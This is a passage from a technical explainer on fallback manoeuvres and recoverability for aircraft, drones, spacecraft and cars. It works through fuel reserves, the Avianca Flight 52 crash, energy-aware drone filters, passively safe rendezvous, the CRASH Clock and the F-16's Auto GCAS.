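A fallback for an aircraft therefore has to end on the ground. A state is recoverable if there is at least one landing site $i$ for which

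$$e \ge E_i(x) + E_{\text{res}} \quad \text{and site } i \text{ is usable at time } t + T_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the energy needed to fly to the site and land, $T_i(x)$ is the time this takes, and $E_{\text{res}}$ is a reserve. The proof has to cover the whole route, including terrain, traffic and wind. It also needs a forecast, because a runway that is open now may be closed when the aircraft arrives.

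Aircraft that recharge in flight are an exception, because they can regain energy. A solar aircraft that draws 100 watts needs 1.2 kilowatt-hours in its battery at dusk to last a 12-hour night, and 1.4 kilowatt-hours for a 14-hour night. If it can always collect that much during the day, it can stay up until something wears out. Its state has to include the time of day and the season, because a charging cycle that works in June may fail in December.

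*Clarity-Driven Adaptive Mission Planning for a Solar-Powered Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2026) tested a related idea on a boat that adjusted its speed to its measured battery charge during three-hour missions. These missions were too short to show that the battery would last through a night, although the boat would still float with an empty battery.

### Ten minutes of loiter, or four

Suppose an aircraft has 60 minutes of fuel. The only open field is 20 minutes away, and the crew want to land with 30 minutes of fuel in reserve. They can loiter for 10 minutes before they have to head for the field.

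If a headwind means the flight to the field takes 26 minutes, the crew can loiter for only 4 minutes. For an aircraft that flies at 100 knots, a headwind of 23 knots is enough. At 33 knots the flight takes 30 minutes, and they have to leave at once.

If the crew loiter for 10 minutes and only then discover the 23-knot headwind, they land with 24 minutes of fuel instead of the 30-minute reserve. They would do better to fly to the field first and circle there. They would have the same time to loiter, 10 minutes in still air or 4 with the headwind, but they would not have to guess the wind and could see whether the field was still open.

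An aircraft with only one airfield within reach depends on that airfield staying open. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) describes a filter that corrects an aircraft's course to keep several runways within reach. In one simulation, the filter kept two runways reachable throughout the approach. When the researchers shortened the time available for landing, the intended runway went out of reach and the filter steered to another.

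After an engine failure, an aircraft's main store of energy is its height, which it loses while a computer plans the landing. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) measured how long this planning takes when the path must also limit the risk to other air traffic. Finding a path took 2.9 seconds on average for the best landing site alone and 15.7 seconds when the planner compared several sites. With a joint measure of risk, comparing several sites took almost 30 seconds on average and more than six minutes in the slowest case. An aircraft sinking at 5 metres per second loses 150 metres in 30 seconds and 1,800 metres in six minutes. The paper therefore recommends preparing these comparisons before the flight.

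*Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (2026) computes the set of states from which a fixed-wing aircraft without propulsion can still land safely. The aircraft may temporarily exceed its normal operating limits, within a fixed budget. An aircraft with worn components gets a smaller budget, so it can land safely from fewer states.

### How airlines keep a landing within reach

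Airline fuel rules apply the same condition. Under International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards, a jet normally carries fuel for the trip, a margin for unforeseen factors, fuel to reach an *alternate aerodrome* if it cannot land at its destination, and a *final reserve* for 30 minutes of holding at 1,500 feet. Crews may not plan to use the final reserve. If they calculate that they will land with less than that amount, they must declare an emergency with the words "mayday fuel".

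Some islands are too remote to have an alternate. An aircraft bound for such an *isolated aerodrome* instead carries enough fuel to fly for about two hours after reaching it. The crew also work out a *point of no return*, beyond which they can no longer turn back. If the aircraft has fuel for a time $F$ besides its final reserve, flies out at a ground speed $v_{out}$ and would return at $v_{back}$, it reaches this point after

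$$t = \frac{F\,v_{back}}{v_{out} + v_{back}}$$

Suppose an airliner has 8 hours of fuel besides its reserve and flies at an airspeed of 450 knots into a 50-knot headwind. It covers the ground at 400 knots on the way out and would return at 500, so it reaches the point of no return after 4 hours and 27 minutes. An island 2,400 nautical miles from the departure airport is then another hour and 33 minutes away. The aircraft would arrive with two hours of fuel above its reserve, so the crew should continue only if they expect to be able to land between about an hour and a half and three and a half hours after the point of no return. Beyond that point, they can't fly back without using the reserve, so a bad forecast is of little use to them.

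Twin-engined airliners have another limit, because losing one engine slows them and leaves them dependent on the other. Their route must stay within 60 minutes of a suitable aerodrome at single-engine speed, unless an authority has approved a longer diversion. Many have approval for 180 minutes, which at 400 knots is 1,200 nautical miles, enough for most ocean crossings.

This limit assumes still air. Against a 50-knot headwind, the same 1,200 miles take 3 hours and 26 minutes, and the fuel plan has to cover the difference. Other supplies can run out before the fuel does. An airliner's cargo hold has a limited amount of fire-extinguishing gas, so for long diversions the airline also has to show that the gas will last until landing.

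### Avianca Flight 52

On 25 January 1990, an Avianca Boeing 707 flying from Medellín to New York ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The official account is NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The flight plan divided the fuel like this:

| Purpose | Fuel | Time |
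|---|---|---|
| Flight to New York | 55,520 lb | 4 h 40 min |
| Reserve | 4,510 lb | 28 min |
| Flight to the alternate, Boston | 7,600 lb | 30 min |
| Holding | 4,800 lb | 30 min |
| **Total** | **72,430 lb** | **6 h 8 min** |

The aircraft left with about 80,000 pounds of fuel, more than the plan required. But bad weather had slowed traffic into New York, and controllers made the flight hold three times, for 19, 29 and 29 minutes. The plan had allowed for 30 minutes of holding, and the flight held for 77.

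The NTSB's figures suggest that the crew lost the option of diverting to Boston, their alternate, with reserves intact well before the second hold ended at 20:12. At 19:42, just before that hold began, the flight engineer recorded 17,000 pounds of fuel. Pan American's dispatchers calculated that flying from New York to Boston in still air would have taken 14,100 pounds, including a missed approach and 30 minutes of holding there. That left 2,900 pounds, enough for about 19 minutes of holding, and the aircraft had not yet reached New York. The tailwind assumed in the flight plan would have added only a few minutes.

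The crew first told controllers about this at 20:46, towards the end of the third hold. During that hold, controllers had told them to expect clearance at 20:30, then 20:39, then 21:05. Each extension was short enough to seem tolerable. A monitor that recalculated the fuel needed to reach Boston before accepting each extension would have rejected one well before then.

Boston would have been a poor alternate anyway. At 20:50 its cloud base was at ground level and visibility was an eighth of a mile. The NTSB found that Boston had not met the weather requirements for an alternate even when the flight departed (reproduced in FAA, 2022). The crew had neither received nor asked for the latest forecast.

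The first officer told the controller that the aircraft could hold for about five more minutes, and then that it could no longer reach Boston. A second controller, who was arranging the approach, missed the part about Boston and passed on only the five-minute limit. The first officer had also asked for "priority", which did not oblige controllers to do anything specific.

At 21:23 the crew abandoned their approach in wind shear, 200 feet above the ground, without seeing the runway. The captain told the first officer to declare an emergency. The first officer told the controllers that they were running out of fuel, but did not use the word "emergency". A controller then sent the aircraft about 15 miles north-east for another approach and asked whether it had enough fuel for that. "I guess so," the first officer replied. The engines began to fail nine minutes after the missed approach, and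 the aircraft crashed 16 miles from the airport.

The NTSB said the probable cause was the crew's poor fuel management and their failure to communicate the emergency. It also criticised the management of air traffic, the crew's failure to use a dispatch service during the flight, and the lack of standard terms for low fuel. The last criticism matters for automated systems too, because a fallback that needs other people to clear the way works only if they understand the message.

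### Energy-aware filters for drones

Small drones have much shorter deadlines. *meSch* (Naveed, Dang and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter for several battery-powered drones that share one charging station, which may be moving. It extends eware, a filter for single drones described in *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025). In eware, a state is safe if the battery is not empty. The fallback ends within a set distance of the charging station.

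In each decision cycle, *meSch* does the following for every drone:

1. It predicts where the charging station will be in 18 seconds and places a meeting point above it.
2. It calculates a reserve for landing, large enough to reach the farthest point where the station is likely to be, with 95 per cent confidence.
3. It plans a path that continues the mission for 2 more seconds and then goes to the meeting point.
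4. It simulates the battery along this path, assuming the fastest possible discharge. If the charge stays above the reserve, the drone commits to the new path. Otherwise it follows the path from the previous cycle to the charger.

This is the Simplex check with the battery added to the state. By induction, no drone runs out of charge if every drone passes the check at the start and the planner can always find a return path.

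Naveed and colleagues compared versions of the filter in simulations with four drones. With the energy check, no drone fell below the minimum charge in eight visits to the charger. When they removed the check and kept only the rule that spaces the visits apart, drones fell below the minimum four times in four visits. In a larger simulation, 40 drones returned to a fixed charger with 3 per cent of their charge left on average, and to a moving one with 8 per cent.

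These margins are thin. The battery model in the smaller simulations drains a full battery in about 150 seconds. If the 40 drones used the same model, 3 per cent of a charge lasts 4.5 seconds, and one gust outdoors could use up more than that. Hardware tests used three drones with a fixed charger and two with a charging rover, all flown indoors while 17 cameras tracked their positions. Communication and computing took about 0.6 seconds per cycle, within the 1.5 seconds allowed.

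The assumption that recharging takes no time matters even more. To prevent a queue, the filter requires the drone that is $k$ places behind the first to have a remaining flight time of more than

$$T_R + T_E + k\,(T_{ch} + T_{bf})$$

where $T_R$ is the 18 seconds for the return, $T_E$ is the decision interval, $T_{ch}$ is the charging time and $T_{bf}$ is a buffer of 15 seconds. With instant charging and an interval of 1.5 seconds, the second drone needs 34.5 seconds and the third 49.5. If charging took 150 seconds, the second drone would already need 184.5, more than a full battery provides. Real batteries usually take longer to charge than to drain, so a team like this would need quick battery swaps or more chargers.

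*SOTER* (2018), an earlier framework for programming safe robots, avoids the queue by landing the drone where it is. Its monitor switches to a verified landing controller when the charge might otherwise become too low to land from the maximum permitted height. Landing on the spot takes much less energy than flying home, but it is safe only if the ground below is suitable, so a drone over a lake or a crowd must fly home instead.

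Other designs use simple charge thresholds. In *DSWM* (2026), a simulation of drones that serve as mobile phone masts, a drone returns to its station when its charge falls below 15 per cent, which is 82 watt-hours of its 548 watt-hour battery. If the drone draws 600 watts, that charge lasts about 8 minutes, enough to fly 4.9 kilometres at 10 metres per second in still air, or half that distance against a wind of 5 metres per second. *Optimizing Age of Trust and Throughput in Multi-Hop UAV-Aided IoT Networks* (2025) sets the threshold at the energy needed to fly the next leg and then return to base. That rule adapts to distance, but a designer would still have to add a margin for wind.

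*Energy-Aware Wind-Resilient Routing for Truck-Assisted Multi-UAV Delivery under Wind Uncertainty* (2026) replayed recordings from a weather station in a simulation of delivery drones. When the planner ignored wind, the rate of failed returns was 19.6 per cent. Replanning during the flight reduced it to 8.7 per cent, and planning with a margin for uncertain wind reduced it to 2.8 per cent. Replanning helps less because, by the time the wind changes, the drone may already have used the energy it needs to return. Even 2.8 per cent is far too high for a last line of defence, so the margin would have to be larger or the flights shorter.

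The way a drone waits affects its endurance too. In the power formula that *DSWM* uses, the power needed to push air downwards and hold the drone up is multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\sqrt{1+q^2} - q}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{V}{v_0}\right)^2$$

where $V$ is the drone's speed and $v_0$ is the speed at which its rotors push air down in a hover. In a hover the factor is 1. When the drone flies at twice $v_0$, it falls to 0.49. Other parts of the power rise with speed, so flying fast is expensive as well, but a slow circle can use less energy than hovering.

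A drone cannot always use the last few per cent of its battery charge. *Battery-Aware Predictive Trajectory Planning and Control for Multirotors Under Disturbances* (2026) simulates a 150-second flight through three gusty areas, with a battery whose condition limits the motors' output. Such a drone may nominally have enough energy to get home but lack the thrust to hold its course in a gust.

### Coasting past a space station

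Drifting with its engines off is only a temporary fallback for a spacecraft. The spacecraft needs no fuel to stay in orbit, but without control it slowly moves relative to everything else in orbit.

Space engineers call an approach to another spacecraft *passively safe* if the approaching craft would coast clear of the target after losing thrust. This differs from the passive motion safety of robots because the craft keeps moving and must not collide at all. *Agile Tradespace Exploration for Space Rendezvous Mission Design via Transformers* (2025) defines passive safety for spacecraft with a time limit. The craft must stay outside a safety zone throughout its planned path, and for a set period of drifting after losing control at any point on that path.

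One example in *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) sets the zone as a sphere with a 25-metre radius and the period as one orbit, which takes 92 minutes at that height. The planner also accounts for engines that fail partway through a burn, because a partial burn can send the craft somewhere that neither a full burn nor no burn would.

A one-orbit test can miss a slow drift towards the target. A craft in a slightly lower orbit moves faster than the target, and for a height difference $\delta a$ it gains $3\pi\,\delta a$ on the target per orbit. Suppose the craft is 2 kilometres behind the target and 10 metres lower, on a circular orbit in the same plane. It gains 94 metres per orbit, so it passes the test, but after 21 orbits, or about 32 hours, it enters the sphere. If nobody has regained control by then, the craft may hit the target.

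At exactly the same height as the target, it would keep its distance in an ideal model. Real orbits have disturbances such as air drag, which still matters a few hundred kilometres up. If drag lowers the craft by one metre more per orbit than the target, the gap closes by

$$\frac{3\pi}{2}N^2 \text{ metres}$$

after $N$ orbits. From 1 kilometre behind, the craft would reach the target in less than a day. Small errors in steering have similar effects. A burn that is wrong by 1 centimetre per second along the direction of travel shifts the craft by about 165 metres in one orbit, more than six times the radius of the sphere. The planner in *Agile Tradespace Exploration* therefore includes both burn errors and navigation errors in its prediction of the drift.

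A spacecraft close to its target may have no passively safe path, meaning one that avoids a collision even if all its thrusters fail. *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) follows NASA's two-phase convention for approaches to the International Space Station. The craft must stay on a passively safe path in the first phase. In the second, it only needs to be able to avoid the station with the thrusters that still work after a partial failure. This looser requirement is hard to avoid, because a craft that is about to dock has to be heading for the station.

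Drift is harder to predict near the Moon. *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit* (2025) plans an approach on a long, looping lunar orbit, with an added margin for uncertainty. It notes that errors from its simplified equations can be significant near the point closest to the Moon. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) corrects for such errors by checking each finished plan with a fuller model. If a drifting craft would enter the safety zone, the planner assumes larger engine errors than expected and plans again. The new path is safer but stays further from the target.

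### The CRASH Clock

Drifting is even riskier when thousands of satellites do it at once. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long it would take, if all satellites stopped manoeuvring, for two tracked objects in low Earth orbit to come close enough that they might collide. This time, called the CRASH Clock, was 5.5 days for June 2025.

The calculation treats satellites like molecules in a gas. In a shell of volume $V$ containing $n$ satellites per cubic kilometre, possible collisions happen at a rate of

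$$\Gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n^2 A\,v\,V$$

where $v$ is the typical speed at which two satellites meet, and $A$ is the area that one must pass through to come dangerously close to the other. Because the density is squared, twice as many satellites produce four times as many possible collisions.

Thiele and colleagues expect one possible collision in about 11 days in the 550-kilometre shell, where many of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites fly. They assume a speed $v$ of 10 kilometres per second and an area $A$ of 300 square metres. The rate for a single satellite is $nAv$, where $n$ is the number of satellites per unit volume. This gives one possible collision in more than 50 years. Drifting is therefore a reasonable fallback for one broken satellite but a poor one for the whole shell. Stopping has the same limitation for robotaxis when many of them stop on one street.

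The table gives values from Thiele and colleagues and from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* web page, which tracks the estimate. The last column follows from the paper's formula for the probability of at least one possible collision, $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the clock's value.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
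| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The values depend heavily on what counts as a possible collision. The main estimate counts any two satellites whose centres pass within 10 metres of each other. Some Starlink satellites are about 30 metres long, so at that distance they might hit or miss, depending on their orientation. With a limit of 4.8 metres, the clock for June 2025 is 23 days instead of 5.5, and the clock for 2018 is 701 days instead of 164. With either limit, the clock fell by a factor of about 30 between 2018 and June 2025, so the trend is much more certain than the values themselves.

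The estimate has also changed. Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision* reported the first version, which gave 2.8 days for June 2025. The Outer Space Institute says the researchers revised the paper after feedback. According to FOD News' *New Peer-Reviewed Study Puts CRASH Clock LEO Collision Risk at 2.5 Days*, the study appeared in *Acta Astronautica* in July 2026. FOD News calls the result a "2.5-day margin for error", which is misleading because the clock gives an average waiting time. The first collision could come within hours, or much later.

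Thiele and colleagues compared the gas formula's estimate of how often objects pass close to each other with a simulation that used the objects' actual orbits, and the results agreed to within a factor of two. In one run, a piece of debris passed within 30 metres of a satellite in the first three hours. Avoidance manoeuvres currently keep such encounters from becoming collisions. Starlink satellites made 148,696 of them between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes.

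A solar storm could interrupt these manoeuvres. It heats and expands the upper atmosphere, which increases drag and makes orbits harder to predict. During a storm in May 2024, nearly half of the active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days to maintain altitude. A satellite's position can be uncertain by several kilometres in such conditions, so its operator may be unable to tell which way to move it to avoid a collision.

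Operators can gain some time by arranging their satellites to stay clear of each other for as long as possible without control. Drag, which the simulation leaves out, would gradually undo that arrangement, and a storm would speed this up.

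## Combining several fallbacks and timing the switch

A fallback that expires is still useful if another can take over before it expires. An aircraft can circle until its fuel runs low and then land. Fallbacks that each work only from some states can also complement each other, as braking and swerving do for a car approaching a post.

Let $R_i$ be the set of states from which fallback number $i$ reaches a safe end state without a collision, and let $V$ be the set of states that the machine visits. With $n$ fallbacks, the machine always has a way out if

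$$V \subseteq R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n$$

No single $R_i$ has to contain all of $V$. The monitor allows a command only if the next state lies in at least one of these sets, and it has to record which one. For example, if a car can avoid a collision by swerving in only one direction, its controller needs that record to choose the direction.

### What a handover has to prove

When one fallback follows another, the designer has to show that every state in which the first can leave the machine, including the effects of wind and control errors, lies in the set from which the second works. If obstacles move, this has to be true at the time of the handover. Proving each fallback separately is not enough. Suppose a drone's first fallback brakes it to a hover and its second lands it. The landing controller is proven to work at sideways speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second, but in gusty wind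 the braking controller may leave the drone drifting at 0.8. The drone may then tip over on landing, even though each controller does what its designers proved.

Before switching fallbacks in the middle of a manoeuvre, a system needs to check that the new fallback is safe given the machine's actual motion. For example, a proof that braking is safe doesn't apply to a car sliding sideways halfway through a swerve if the proof assumes straight travel. Blending two fallbacks is no safer, because averaging a left and a right swerve around a post would steer the car straight into it.

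*Real-Time Motion Planning for Agile Autonomous Vehicles* (Frazzoli, Dahleh and Feron, 2002) builds the handovers into its model of a small helicopter. The model has 25 steady motions, which combine five speeds with five turning rates, and 600 short manoeuvres that lead from each steady motion to each of the others. The planner can switch between steady motions only through one of these manoeuvres. *Formal Verification of Maneuver Automata for Parameterized Motion Primitives* (Heß, Althoff and Sattel) studies how to verify such networks formally. It argues that no finite set of test scenarios is enough for a robot with continuous choices in partly unknown surroundings.

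### Losing several fallbacks at once

A car that can stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive to the next exit can lose all three fallbacks at once if they all need the front camera and low sun blinds it. It may then only be able to brake in a straight line.

Suppose two fallbacks each fail independently once in 1,000 uses. Both then fail together once in a million uses. If they also share a camera that fails once in 5,000 uses, both fail about 200 times in a million. A third fallback that uses the same camera would hardly improve this figure. A better addition would be one that works without the camera, such as following the last verified path for a few seconds using only wheel speeds and a gyroscope. To find such dependencies, a designer can list everything each fallback needs, including power, maps and radio links, and cross out one item at a time to see which fallbacks remain.

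### τ-safety: a fixed time to think again

The planner of Frazzoli and colleagues grows a tree of trajectories from the vehicle's current state. It picks a random place, simulates steering the vehicle there while ignoring obstacles, then keeps the resulting trajectory if it has no collisions. Each branch ends with the vehicle at rest or, for an aeroplane, in a steady turn.

Among moving obstacles, a resting place that is free when the vehicle arrives may not stay free. A point 30 metres in front of an obstacle approaching at 10 metres per second is free for 3 seconds. The planner therefore accepts a resting place only if it is *τ-safe*, meaning the vehicle can stay there for at least $\tau$ seconds without a collision. If the planner has found no better plan by the time the vehicle arrives, it still has at least $\tau$ seconds to find one.

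When no obstacles move, $\tau$ can be infinite, and the resting place is an invariant set. Otherwise the guarantee is weak, because a τ-safe state can still be an inevitable collision state (ICS), for instance in a dead end with something approaching. The vehicle also needs time to get away, so if leaving takes 4 seconds, a $\tau$ of 10 seconds leaves only 6 for planning. Frazzoli and colleagues recommend a $\tau$ long enough for the next search to be very likely to succeed, but success isn't guaranteed.

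The method also assumes that the planner knows in advance how the obstacles will move, or at least has a conservative estimate. Frazzoli and colleagues call this assumption very limiting.

The planner ran 1,000 times per scenario in simulation. In the hardest scenario, the vehicle had to pass through 10-metre doors in two walls that slid sideways at up to 20 metres per second. A ground robot with half that top speed found a route in 1.3 seconds on average, but the standard deviation was 8.4 seconds, so some searches must have taken far longer. The helicopter needed 52 seconds on average. To stay safe, a vehicle only has to find another $\tau$-safe resting place, which is usually easier than finding a route to the goal. Today's computers are also much faster than the 300 MHz machine used in these tests. But a designer should still base $\tau$ on the slowest searches rather than the average.

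### A library of emergency manoeuvres

In *Emergency Maneuver Library*, Arora, Choudhury and colleagues prepare many fallbacks for a full-size helicopter, the Boeing Unmanned Little Bird. The helicopter may brake at no more than 0.75 metres per second squared, so it needs almost 2,100 metres to stop from 56 metres per second. If it instead turns at its permitted bank angle of 25 degrees, it follows a circle with a radius of about 690 metres, or less as it slows down. It can therefore turn away from a mountain that it could not stop in front of, if its sensors have found clear air to one side.

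The researchers generated 500 manoeuvres that combine braking with different turns, climbs and descents and end in a hover. Checking all of them during flight would take too long, so they choose a small set in advance. Simply taking the manoeuvres that are most likely to be free would be a mistake, because similar manoeuvres tend to hit the same obstacle. For two manoeuvres $a$ and $b$, the chance that at least one is free is

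$$P(a \text{ or } b) = P(a) + P(b) - P(a \text{ and } b)$$

Suppose each manoeuvre is collision-free half the time. Two nearly identical left turns might both be collision-free at once 45 per cent of the time, so having both available gives a 55 per cent chance of escape. If a left turn and a right turn are both collision-free at once only 25 per cent of the time, the chance is 75 per cent.

Arora and colleagues choose five manoeuvres from 500 by adding one at a time, always the one that most raises the chance of escape. This takes about 2,500 calculations, whereas comparing every possible set would mean checking 255 billion. They prove that the result achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible probability of escape, because a manoeuvre helps less when the library already has more in it. In their example at 25 metres per second, adding more than five manoeuvres brings little further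 benefit.

This probability only measures how good the library is. The guarantee comes from a check made in flight. The software looks up the manoeuvres for the state the helicopter will reach next and keeps those that stay entirely within space the sensors have found to be empty. If none is left, the helicopter carries out one that passed in the previous step.

In four months of flight tests, the helicopter flew at up to 56 metres per second. In one test it approached a large simulated wall, and its manoeuvres became unusable one after another as they began to intersect the wall. It carried out an emergency manoeuvre when its next state would no longer have been safe. In seven landing flights at Quantico, Virginia, the helicopter always stayed below the speed the library permitted. A rule based on stopping distance would have required it to fly considerably slower.

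The flights also showed how the fallbacks depend on one sensor. As the helicopter turned, its sensor covered the space ahead less densely, which lowered the speed limit based on stopping distance but not the one based on the library. But when the sensor turned to inspect the landing site, it stopped scanning for obstacles elsewhere, so the known space shrank relative to the helicopter and the permitted speed fell.

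The method assumes that obstacles don't move, and Arora and colleagues left the effects of wind to later work. A bird, another aircraft or a strong gust could therefore invalidate every manoeuvre in the library.

### gatekeeper: following the plan for as long as possible

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, allow for surroundings that change. Their program sits between a machine's planner and its controller, and accepts a plan only together with a backup that can follow it. At each update, it does the following:

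1. It simulates the new plan for a time $T_S$, starting with the longest time it considers, and then the backup.
2. It accepts the combination if the whole trajectory stays in space known to be safe and ends in a set where the backup can keep the machine.
3. If not, it shortens $T_S$ and tries again.
4. If no $T_S$ works, the machine continues with the combination it accepted last.

Searching over $T_S$ lets gatekeeper accept some plans that a monitor with a fixed switch time would reject. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second is 25 metres from a post. Its planned path swerves around the post, but its only backup is to brake in a straight line, which takes 28.6 metres. A monitor that checks only one control cycle of the plan followed by braking would reject the plan. But gatekeeper can also check two seconds of swerving followed by braking, which works if the road beyond the post is clear.

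*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that the simpler monitor, known as model predictive shielding, is a special case of gatekeeper, and that gatekeeper lets the normal controller act wherever the simpler monitor would. But gatekeeper also makes the car depend more on its stored plan. Halfway through the swerve, braking alone would no longer prevent a collision, so the car has to be able to follow the plan even if the planning software fails.

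The proof is by induction, as for the stored plans described earlier. It requires an acceptable plan at the start, a bound on disturbances such as wind, and a map that never marks an unsafe place as safe. The margin gatekeeper allows for wind is larger than the present plan needs. If the margin were only just large enough, a gust could push the machine so close to the edge that no new plan would pass the check, and the machine would be safe but have to stay in its backup state indefinitely.

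In the main simulation, a helicopter patrols a spreading forest fire for 50 minutes. It should fly at 15 metres per second, 100 metres from the fire's edge. It receives a heat image every 10 seconds and plans for the fire to spread at up to 8 km/h, or 2.2 metres per second. The fire could therefore advance 22 metres between images, but the helicopter can easily outrun it using the backup manoeuvre, which is to fly directly away.

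| Method | Mean distance | Closest approach | Mean speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 98 m | 32 m inside the fire | 15.1 m/s | Became unsafe three times |
| FASTER, a planner with a finite horizon | 101 m | 40 m | 12.6 m/s | Stayed out, but the fire surrounded it |
| Backup filter, which mixes in the backup's commands | 240 m | 81 m | 10.1 m/s | Safe but slow |
| gatekeeper | 108 m | 49 m | 14.9 m/s | Safe and close to the target |

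FASTER flew into a pocket in the fire's edge because its horizon was too short. gatekeeper did not enter because it could not confirm a way out. Each decision took gatekeeper only 3.4 milliseconds because it searches for a single number. Agrawal and colleagues had to adapt both rival methods to a moving fire, so the comparison is little evidence of how well those methods work in the settings they were made for. They also tested gatekeeper on a real quadrotor among obstacles that it detected in flight. A follow-up, *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025), derives limits on how much performance the method can lose.

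Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, apply the same principle to road vehicles.

### What a late switch costs

A car at 20 metres per second travels 6 metres in 0.3 seconds. If the monitor, computer and brakes together take that long to respond, the car needs 34.6 metres to stop instead of 28.6. If the normal controller is also accelerating at 3 metres per second squared during the delay, the car needs 37.3 metres, because it brakes from a higher speed. The monitor must therefore simulate the fallback from the state the machine will be in when the fallback starts, assuming the longest possible delay.

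Switching early avoids this risk but interrupts manoeuvres that would have gone well. Magdici, Ye and Althoff, in *Determining the Maximum Time Horizon for Vehicles to Safely Follow a Trajectory*, calculate how long a car can follow its plan while an emergency manoeuvre is still available, so that it doesn't have to generate a new one at every step. Their algorithm uses an upper and a lower bound on this time, and only the lower bound is safe to rely on.

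### The F-16's last useful moment

Fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. A collision avoidance system that took over too early would spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire, and pilots would switch it off. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter force, therefore requires the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision.

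A fixed warning time cannot meet this requirement. The table compares two dives over flat ground, a shallow one and one at roughly the speed and angle of the Arizona dive described at the beginning. The assumed recovery is one second to react and roll the wings level, followed by a pull-up at 5 g.

| | Shallow dive | Steep dive |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and angle | 250 m/s, 5° | 335 m/s, 55° |
| Height lost before the pull-up | 22 m | 275 m |
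| Height lost during the pull-up | 6 m | 1,220 m |
| Latest start before impact | 1.3 s | 5.4 s |

A system that always acted 5.4 seconds before impact would interrupt the shallow dive at 118 metres, although 28 metres would be enough, and one that always acted at 1.3 seconds would be far too late in the steep dive. Auto GCAS therefore has to compare the recovery with the terrain. It uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain database, and starts the recovery "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). In the steep dive, the aircraft would lose another 82 metres of height if the recovery started 0.3 seconds later.

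According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, the Arizona pilot's instructor called on him to recover at 12,320 feet and again two seconds later at 10,800. Just under two seconds after that, as the instructor called a third time, the system took over at 8,760 feet. The site's writer interviewed several current and former F-16 pilots, and none disliked the system. The sample is small, but it suggests that unnecessary interventions are rare.

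The Air Force developed Auto GCAS after many working aircraft were flown into the ground. DefenceTalk reports 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Installation began in 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots saved, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The two counts were probably made at different times.

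AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. The saves alone can't confirm this figure, because they don't include crashes that the system failed to prevent. They are still strong evidence that the fallback works, especially where the pilot was unconscious.

The pull-up recovery needs working controls and enough airspeed, so it cannot be relied on in a stall or after serious damage. An error in the aircraft's position or in the terrain map can make the pull-up start too late, and a new mast may be missing from the map. At the end of a steep canyon, the aircraft may have room to turn but not to climb out. Adding turns to the system would help there, but they would depend on the same position data and map.

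Auto GCAS also doesn't protect against other aircraft. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a second system that does, and one that combines the two. Running the two separately could repeat the mistake of checking each lorry on its own, because a pull-up to avoid the ground may hit an aircraft above, and a dive to avoid that aircraft may hit the ground. A combined system has to test each manoeuvre against both dangers.

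### Making a fallback exist

If no manoeuvre works in some state, a designer can change the conditions so that one does, most simply by making the vehicle slow down. Suppose a car can see only 15 metres to a blind corner, needs 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It can stop in time for a fixed obstacle from 45 km/h. If a cyclist might come round the corner towards it at 5 metres per second, the car must slow to 30 km/h to stop before they meet. Driving the last 50 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h adds 2.4 seconds.

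On a single-track road, a car that slows to a stop still blocks the way, so it needs a refuge, such as a passing place, if an oncoming lorry might not stop. Suppose both vehicles travel at 10 metres per second, the car can reverse at 3 metres per second, and it first sees the lorry at 200 metres. Ignoring the time needed to change direction and pull in, the car can beat the lorry to a passing place up to 100 metres ahead or 85 metres behind. If the places are empty and no more than 185 metres apart, the car can always reach one in time. In fog that halves the visibility, they would have to be no more than about 93 metres apart, so a car on a road with places 185 metres apart should wait for the fog to lift.

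Reserved airspace does the same for aircraft. If the authorities keep everyone else out of a holding circle, an aircraft can stay there safely for as long as its fuel lasts. The reservation also has to be large enough for every aircraft that may need it at once. If ten drones rely on one circle and a lost radio link sends them all there, they need ten different heights. At 30 metres apart, these would span 270 metres, more than twice the 120-metre height limit that European rules set for small drones. The operator would have to reserve more circles or keep fewer drones in the air.

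## Acting when harm can no longer be ruled out

A robot in a station concourse cannot reserve space for itself or slow everyone else down. Under a conservative model, the test for inevitable collision states (ICS) soon flags every state there, so the robot needs another way to tell good positions from bad ones.

### Replacing yes or no with a probability

In 2010, two groups proposed nearly the same solution. For each manoeuvre, the robot calculates how likely a collision is, and the state gets the lowest of these probabilities:

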